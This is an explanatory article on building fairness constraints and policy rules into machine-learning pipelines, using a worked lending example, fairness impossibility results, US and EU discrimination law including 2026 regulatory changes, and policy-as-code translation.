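# How fairness and policy rules are built into machine-learning pipelines, and whether they hold in use

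## Pipelines, groups and the measures of fairness

Banks, employers, benefit offices and online platforms use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a payment, and which posts stay up. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then uses to make predictions about new ones. Anti-discrimination law, data-protection law and internal policies limit how these organisations may build and use models, and engineers have to turn those limits into requirements a computer can check.

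Algorithmic fairness is the study of discrimination by such models. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces several of the field's basic definitions to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed them for educational and employment tests and showed that they conflict. The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as comparable white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct, for reasons that simple arithmetic explains.

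Organisations place two kinds of requirements on their models, fairness constraints and policy rules. A fairness constraint is a required statistical relation between groups, for instance that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. A policy rule is an instruction about data, purposes, model behaviour or decisions. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) gives an example from Regulation B, a US credit regulation that forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A lender can obey that rule and still approve one group far more often than another. The rule can also make a fairness constraint harder to check, because a lender that may not ask about race cannot simply count its approvals by race.

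### The stages of a pipeline

The model is only one part of a pipeline, which runs from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides the pipeline into seven stages, and a lender could impose a requirement at any of them.

The pipeline starts with a viability assessment, where the lender asks whether to use a model at all, and a policy rule can end the project here. Problem formulation then turns a vague aim ("creditworthiness") into something a computer can predict, such as a missed payment. This choice alone can create a disparity. One US health-care algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and so directed less extra care to Black patients. During data collection, rules govern which questions the lender may ask and whose records it may use. Preparation covers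 filling in missing values and choosing the variables. Even a routine decision at this stage, such as deleting incomplete records instead of filling the gaps, can shift the results for different groups.

At the modelling stage, engineers can build a fairness constraint into the training algorithm. In testing, they can require the model to meet the same constraint before release. Deployment and monitoring involve deciding where to set the cut-off score, how much discretion to leave to staff, and which figures to track over time.

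Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, group the same work into five stages and stress that harm can originate in each. Black and colleagues gathered about 1,000 fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a specific stage of the pipeline. Most of those were about modelling, and few were about viability, problem formulation or monitoring.

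### The lending example

A hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants in two groups illustrates the measures. The groups could be defined by any protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 360 would repay a loan, and group B has 400, of whom 160 would repay. The model approves 330 people in group A, of whom 300 repay, and 140 in group B, of whom 112 repay.

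| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B | Constraint that demands equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Would repay, out of all applicants | 360/600 = 60% | 160/400 = 40% | None: a fact about the applicants |
| Selection rate | Approved, out of all applicants | 330/600 = 55% | 140/400 = 35% | Demographic parity |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Approved, out of those who would repay | 300/360 = 83.3% | 112/160 = 70% | Equal opportunity |
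| False-positive rate (FPR) | Approved, out of those who would default | 30/240 = 12.5% | 28/240 = 11.7% | Equalized odds (together with the TPR) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Repay, out of those approved | 300/330 = 90.9% | 112/140 = 80% | Predictive parity |

The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. Here it is 35/55 = 0.64, below the 0.8 that US agencies use as a rule of thumb. Some authors report the false-negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. Here the FNR is the share of good borrowers the model turns away, 16.7% in group A and 30% in group B.

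Members of either group could argue that the same decisions treat them unfairly. A reliable borrower in group B is less likely to get a loan than one in group A, which seems harsh on B. But 20% of approved borrowers in B default, compared with 9.1% in A, and someone in A could take that as proof that the lender held A to a stricter standard.

Lenders usually work with a score rather than a yes or no, and a further measure of fairness for scores is calibration. A score is calibrated when, in every group, the share of people with a given score who repay matches that score. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity at a given cut-off, because approved people in one group may score further above the cut-off than those in the other.

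Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect model, since a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would select 60% of A and 40% of B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The paper proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. Both treat the recorded outcomes as correct, so any bias in the records carries over into the measure. They also require outcome data that a lender mostly lacks, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, calls this dependence on reliable outcome data a practical weakness of equalized odds that demographic parity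 does not share.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The model approves TPR × N × p people who repay and FPR × N × (1 − p) who default. Among the approved, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

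For group A this is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.833 = 0.125, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.117, as in the table.

If the lender builds a new model with a TPR of 80% and a PPV of 80% in both groups, the last two factors are the same for A and B, but the first is still 1.5 for A and 0.667 for B. The false-positive rates are therefore 30% and 13.3%: the model approves 72 of A's 240 defaulters and 32 of B's 240. Better modelling cannot remove this ratio of 2.25, because it comes from the base rates. With equal TPR and PPV, the false-positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the model approves no defaulters, in which case both sides of the identity are zero. COMPAS met neither condition. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

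Demographic parity faces the same obstacle. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is therefore the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 12% for both groups, the lender would approve 52.8% of A and 39.2% of B. The gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, but a model that approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate is useless for telling them apart. Bargh therefore advises checking the base rates before adopting demographic parity.

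A yes-or-no decision can satisfy both equal selection rates and predictive parity, but good borrowers in one group may then be approved less often than those in the other. If the lender approved 35% of each group with a PPV of 80%, it would approve 70% of the good borrowers in B and 46.7% of those in A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups among people with the same true outcome. In the lending example, calibration requires an average score of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. Then 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4, and the only solution is x = 1, y = 0, which is perfect prediction.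 If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem concerns exact equality, and few organisations demand that. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must approach either perfect prediction or equal base rates. That leaves open how much room there is at a tolerance of, say, five points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, set out to measure it. For FPR, FNR and overall accuracy, with a tolerance γ on each and a base-rate gap d, they derived the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that can meet the three tolerances:

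4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With γ = 0.05 and the lending example's gap of 0.20, the share is 75%. Many of those combinations describe poor models, so the figure is a weak guide to model quality. Replacing accuracy with PPV makes the algebra harder, so the team counted solutions by computer for that case. They concluded that FPR, FNR and PPV can be nearly equal across groups, within a tolerance of five percentage points, when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

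The lending example is at that outer edge, and a solution exists. A model that approved 310 people in A (288 of them good) and 145 in B (128 good) would have a TPR of 80% in both groups, FPRs of 9.2% in A and 7.1% in B, and PPVs of 92.9% and 88.3%. But the lender needs a better model for B, not just a different cut-off, because mistakes in that group would have to fall from 76 to 49. Selection rates would still be far apart, at 51.7% and 36.3%.

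Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists of people that met all three tolerances. Of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, only 3 had no solution at any list length. The size of the base-rate gap did not alone determine whether a solution existed. A 20.6-point gap between racial groups in commuting data allowed solutions over a wide range, while an 18.4-point gap between rural and urban pupils in a German exam allowed none; the commuting base rates were much closer to 50%. Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows that suitable lists exist, but not that a model could find them from the available variables. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, worked with trained models instead. They adjusted the models' outputs and improved demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little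 loss of performance.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit on such efforts. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR is always at least the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR) in either group. For the lender, that minimum is 0.20 × 70.8 = 14.2 points if the model stays as informative for group A as it is now. The actual total is 33.3 points, so the minimum accounts for less than half of it. How much of the rest the lender could remove depends on the quality of its scores.

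Their main theorem, however, is that whenever two groups differ in their data, a model can satisfy every fairness criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even if the base rates are equal. The violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about, which makes the result less worrying. On the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria already left no measurable difference. Still, the theorem is a good reason to choose criteria for the harm at stake and not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness.

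### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting race or sex from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, fails when the remaining data contain proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about the protected attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues observed that deleting the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile would hardly conceal a user's sexual orientation, because months of online activity reveal it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies in credit. A combination of variables can also act as a proxy, even if each looks harmless separately.

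Suppose group A has 400 applicants in the north of a city and 200 in the south, while group B has 100 in the north and 300 in the south. A lender that knows only each applicant's district, and approves those in the north, selects 66.7% of A and 25% of B without knowing anyone's group. Sharma's test measures how strongly a variable's most revealing value points to a group. People in group B are 2.25 times as likely as people in A to live in the south (75% against 33.3%), and that ratio is the strength of the evidence. He prefers this measure to a fixed threshold such as "95% of people with this value belong to the group", which would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and 614 for one that makes up 3%.

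Real data contain plenty of such evidence. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the remaining variables. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.68 for race in US employment data to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, with 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender in Taiwanese credit data, chiefly from marital status, age and credit limit. Their AUC of 0.65 was modest but well above chance.

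Proxies do the most damage when the training records are biased. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains how this can happen in mortgage lending. If some loan officers turned down minority applicants too often, a model without race or ethnicity as an input can use location or property type to reproduce their decisions more closely. Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect on census income data by relabelling 20% of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners. Although the models did not have sex as an input, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points. Relabelling all the high-earning women raised it to 55 points. In the employment data, where proxies for race were weak, even full relabelling moved the gap only from 5 to 9 points, a change that could be due to chance.

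In a simulation of lending, however, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that omitting the attribute did better than explicit fairness methods. The data were synthetic, and the study warns that real records may contain stronger proxies. Omitting the attribute can also create disparities. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial-technology lender, found that a model that excluded race and gender could misestimate risk by different amounts for different groups. Risk estimates that accounted for group would have removed the pricing gaps between equally creditworthy borrowers, but US fair-lending law forbids lenders from using them.

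To meet a fairness constraint, engineers therefore have to change something else in the pipeline, and their methods fall into three families. Data-stage methods (called pre-processing in the literature) alter the training data to weaken the link between group and outcome. Training-stage methods (in-processing) build the constraint into the learning procedure. Decision-stage methods (post-processing) adjust the scores or cut-offs of an existing model.

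## What the law asks for and how it becomes a testable requirement

Before engineers change a model to meet a fairness constraint, someone has to decide which constraint the law requires and how large a gap between groups it allows. US federal law and the EU's equality directives forbid discrimination in general terms but set no maximum gap in approval rates or error rates. Agencies, courts and compliance teams have supplied numerical limits, and in 2026 the US government began to withdraw its support for some of those limits.

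### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination recognised in US law, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A lender commits it by marking down women's credit scores, or by using postcodes as an input in order to exclude a racial group. Adjusting scores by group to close a gap may also count, even if the motive is benign.

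Disparate impact requires no such motive. It covers a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an electricity company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees more often, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The doctrine matters for machine learning because a model can produce a large disparity that nobody intended.

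*Griggs* arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a disparate-impact case now proceeds. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an equally effective practice with a smaller disparate impact.

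In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce evidence of a business reason and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress put the burden of persuasion back on the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It kept the rule that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice at fault, which could be difficult when a pipeline combines dozens of variables, a model and a cut-off. However, the Act lets plaintiffs treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated.

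### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

None of this defines how large a disparity has to be to count. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The Guidelines concern employment, but compliance teams in lending have also used the 80% threshold.

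The lending example has a ratio of 0.64, so it fails the 0.8 threshold. To reach 0.8 without changing approvals in group A, the lender would have to approve 176 people in group B, 36 more than now. Only 160 people in B would repay, so at least 16 of those approved would default. The lender could instead keep approvals in B the same and cut those in A from 330 to 262. Even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail, with a ratio of 0.67. This is tolerable only because the rule applies to the first step of the plaintiff's case, and a lender with a perfect model would have an excellent business justification to offer in response.

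The ratio also ignores how many people it describes. A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if both groups had the same underlying selection rate. For two groups of sizes n_A and n_B with a pooled selection rate p, the gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

In the lending example p is 470/1,000 = 0.47, so the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points and the 20-point gap is 6.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that size less than once in a billion trials. The Supreme Court suggested "two or three standard deviations" as grounds for suspicion in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection. Chance would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time.

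| Case | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending example | 330 of 600 (55%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.64 | 6.2 |
| Small lender | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| Large lender | 5,500 of 10,000 (55%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.91 | 7.1 |

The small lender has the same ratio as the lending example, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Two more approvals in B would raise its ratio to 0.82. The large lender passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but chance can't plausibly explain its five-point gap. A significance test on its own would flag almost any large platform, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough applicants.

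Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers. Software that only checks whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 therefore applies only part of the rule. The result also depends on whether the programmer counts approvals or rejections. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, well above 0.8, but the second group is rejected five times as often.

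### What counts as an alternative

Suppose the loans in the example are mortgages and a rejected applicant from group B sues. The lender proves that its model predicts default, so the case depends on whether a less disparate alternative would serve the lender's purpose equally well. The current model approves 470 people, of whom 412 repay. The applicant's expert presents another model that also approves 470 people (310 in A and 160 in B), of whom 412 repay. The number of loans and defaults would stay the same, while the impact ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.77. That ratio still fails the four-fifths rule, but the alternative doesn't have to pass it.

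In most real disputes, the alternative would have some drawback, such as needing an expensive new source of data or losing the lender three good borrowers. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court counted cost and other burdens when deciding whether an alternative was equally effective. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and concludes that the employer should prevail if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is "reasonably debatable". On that view, a plaintiff would need something close to the expert's exact tie. An engineer setting up a search for alternative models therefore has to know how much accuracy an alternative can lose and still count as equally effective, but no US statute gives a figure.

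### The federal retreat in credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. From 1977, its implementing rule, Regulation B, stated that Congress intended an "effects test", also called disparate impact, to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for the regulation, reversed that position in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the act no longer supports claims based on effects alone. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

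*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that, under the official commentary, neutral criteria are still unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. Its publisher, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), is an advocacy organisation that opposes the change. Under the new wording, a lender would still break the rule by using applicants' districts to keep group B out, but not by using them because they predicted repayment, however large the gap.

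The CFPB's case rests mainly on ECOA's wording. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII ("otherwise adversely affect") and the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable") both contain such a phrase. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. The bureau also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when designing policies, or to abandon policies that would widen access to credit.

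Opponents replied that the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it in the same 2015 decision. According to the CFPB, that section differs because its exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The opponents also cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are not intentional, but the CFPB takes the phrase to refer to degrees of intent.

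The critics have a stronger argument from the legislative history. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. The CFPB acknowledges that this is evidence for disparate impact but gives the report less weight than the text. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a lender relies on an AI-driven credit model. Some pointed out that the bureau had given no example of a lender considering race to avoid disparate-impact liability.

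Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI challenged the rule in court on 27 May 2026, arguing among other things that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. The National Fair Housing Alliance said that neither the statute nor the case law had changed. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency, so a judge could still find that ECOA covers disparate impact, though borrowers would have to win that point against the regulator.

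### The federal retreat in employment

Title VII is harder to reinterpret, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's way of applying the doctrine was unconstitutional. The office is concerned that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid one. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

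The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it limits each step of the case accordingly. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice, not outside circumstances, caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative exists. To establish "business necessity", employers need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and educational requirements are presumed to be job-related. A hiring model with even a modest ability to predict performance would probably meet this standard.

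This interpretation is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer, Duke Power, lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious there. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the company lost, but the Court wrote that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The presumption in favour of tests also fits poorly with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to demonstrate that the tests are job-related.

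The opinion guides federal agencies and does not bind courts. Its most immediate target is the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must normally validate the procedure by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study and called the system inconsistent with Title VII.

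The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had reached the White House for review by October. The agency had apparently not published a final rule by early December. The federal personnel office had already removed the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

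Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal the law behind them. The EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. National Law Review points out that employers would lose an accepted way to defend their tests but could still face private lawsuits. Courts might also still find the old validation principles persuasive. An employer that deleted its validation records could therefore destroy its best evidence.

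Data for spotting disparities may also become scarcer. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the EEO-1 and related reports on the makeup of employers' workforces. Private employers with at least 100 staff currently file the EEO-1 each year, counting their employees by job category, sex, race and national origin. These reports don't cover applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a hiring model's impact ratio, but they help agencies decide where to look for disparities.

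### What remains in force in the United States

Borrowers' protection against disparate impact now depends heavily on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate-impact claims under it. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot overturn that decision. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers must rely on state law unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A lender that operates nationally has good reason to keep measuring disparities, whatever the CFPB requires.

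States, however, are moving in different directions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions such as lending and hiring. It required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. The state has since replaced the act with SB 26-189, which drops that requirement and applies from 1 January 2027. Even the original act set no numerical limit. Companies would have had to show reasonable care in their conduct rather than a particular result in their models' output.

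### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives apply the same test to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The directives therefore cover a credit model that disadvantages women, but they leave age discrimination in credit to national law.

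This is a proportionality test. Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim for the lender in the example, and its model is an appropriate means if it predicts defaults. The model is necessary if no other method would achieve that aim with less disadvantage to group B. Even a necessary model may be disproportionate. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The court held that the practice would be disproportionate if the harm to residents outweighed the company's aims, even if no other method worked as well. US law has no equivalent final step of weighing the harm against the aims.

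The court has never set a numerical threshold for the disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case about protection from unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the two-year service requirement. The court doubted that this gap, a ratio of 0.89, was large enough on its face, but said a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted over a long period. A single test before a model's release could not show whether a gap persists.

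The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone brings a claim. Its high-risk category includes, with some exceptions, systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, recruiting staff and deciding on public benefits. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from, how they prepared it and what they assume it measures. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against those biases, and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate.

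Article 10 sets no minimum sample size for a group and no maximum disparity. It regulates the data rather than the decisions, so a provider could satisfy it and still sell a model that discriminates indirectly. Article 4a covers the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

Companies will have to wait for more precise instructions. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the act, including standards on bias and dataset quality. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for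 uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Existing equality law applies in the meantime.

### What a threshold leaves out

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined the Court of Justice's case law and concluded that no fairness metric can replace the court's judgment. Judges decide in each case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, what evidence counts and how large a disparity is too large. They have often relied on common sense rather than statistics. Setting a fixed threshold means making all those choices in advance, usually without anyone noticing.

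The choice of comparison can determine whether a test finds a disparity. Suppose 400 people in group A and 100 in group B have high incomes, while 200 in A and 300 in B have low incomes. The lender approves 71% of high-income applicants and 23% of low-income ones, whichever group they belong to. That produces 330 approvals in A and 140 in B, as in the lending example. The overall impact ratio is 0.64, but within each income band it is 1. Whether the lender has a disparity to explain depends on whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison. Income affects an applicant's ability to repay, but it may also reflect past discrimination in pay. A court can weigh those considerations, but a programmer has to specify which variables the test holds constant.

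Wachter and colleagues nonetheless recommend a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the approved ones, first overall and then within bands of a factor such as income. In the example, group B makes up 49.1% of the rejected and 29.8% of the approved, a difference of 19.3 points that disappears within the bands. Courts and companies would then start from the same figures, and the court would still decide what justifies a gap.

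There are good practical reasons to set a cut-off as well as a standard measure. An automated pipeline may retrain a model every week, and no lawyer will review every version. Without a cut-off fixed beforehand, a team under pressure to release can find a reason to accept almost any gap. Publishing the cut-off also lets regulators compare companies. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools is more cautious. It requires impact ratios but sets no cut-off.

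The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about quotas applies here too, because a company that treats 0.8 as a target has an incentive to adjust decisions until it reaches it. The Guidelines partly address this by using the number to trigger an investigation, not to determine the outcome. A lender could block the release of any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 or a gap of more than two standard deviations until a named employee has recorded the business reason and the alternatives considered. Small disparities that persist would need a separate check over time. The model in the lending example would meet both conditions for blocking, and the lender would have to justify its 20-point gap with evidence about repayment.

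## Turning written policy into rules a pipeline can enforce

A lender can calculate an impact ratio from a list of its decisions, but many policy rules restrict the data a model may learn from, the purposes it may serve, or the steps a company must take before a decision takes effect. Engineers enforce these rules by writing them as code that checks each step of the pipeline and can stop the pipeline, which is called policy as code. For example, if an insurer's data policy contains the sentence "Health data collected for claims may not be used for marketing models," someone has to turn it into an instruction a computer can apply to a particular pipeline job.

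### From a sentence to a rule

The first step is to separate the sentence into its parts. Even a sentence this short leaves several of them open.

| Part | What the sentence supplies | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nothing | Does the rule bind contractors and scheduled jobs as well as staff? |
| Data | Health data collected for claims | Does a customer's number of claims count as health data? |
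| Action | Use for models | Only training, or also testing? |
| Purpose | Marketing | Is a renewal offer marketing? |
| Condition or exception | Nothing | Does the customer's consent make a difference? |

If the insurer's privacy officer decides that the rule binds everyone, covers testing and has no exception for consent, the pipeline must deny any request to train or test a model for marketing if any input has the label CLAIMS_HEALTH. The rule has to name specific actions because a company may allow one use of a dataset and forbid another. *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) describes a vocabulary for shared data that lists "Train" separately from "Query" and "Publish".

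An engineer can then write the rule in a policy language. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses Rego, partly because non-technical staff can read it. Open Policy Agent, the program that runs Rego, decides whether to allow or deny each request. The rules in the study are supposed to deny by default, so the program refuses any request that no rule permits. A forgotten permission then blocks legitimate work and somebody complains, whereas under default allow a forgotten prohibition could go unnoticed for years.

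The study accepts a translated policy only if the code compiles, passes a style checker, and gives the right answers for both requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. For example, the insurer's rule should let a fraud model train on claims data but stop a renewal-campaign model from doing so. Software can also find rules that contradict each other, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does for rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services. But none of these checks can detect a condition that the author forgot. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that enforcement cannot recover it later.

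### How well automatic translation works

Large organisations have thousands of such sentences, so researchers have tried to automate the translation with language models. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that picks out passages likely to contain an obligation or prohibition. A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule, with fields for the actor, the data, conditions, exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would prove compliance. A second model call checks the form for faults, and a third repairs them. The paper compares the results with rules that human reviewers extracted from the same documents.

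| Document | Rule-bearing passages the pipeline found | Match with reviewers' fields (0 to 1) | Extracted rules classed as testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 | 33.3% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, voluntary) | 71% | 0.26 | 43.6% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 76% | 0.26 | 85.7% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% | 0.30 | 75.0% |

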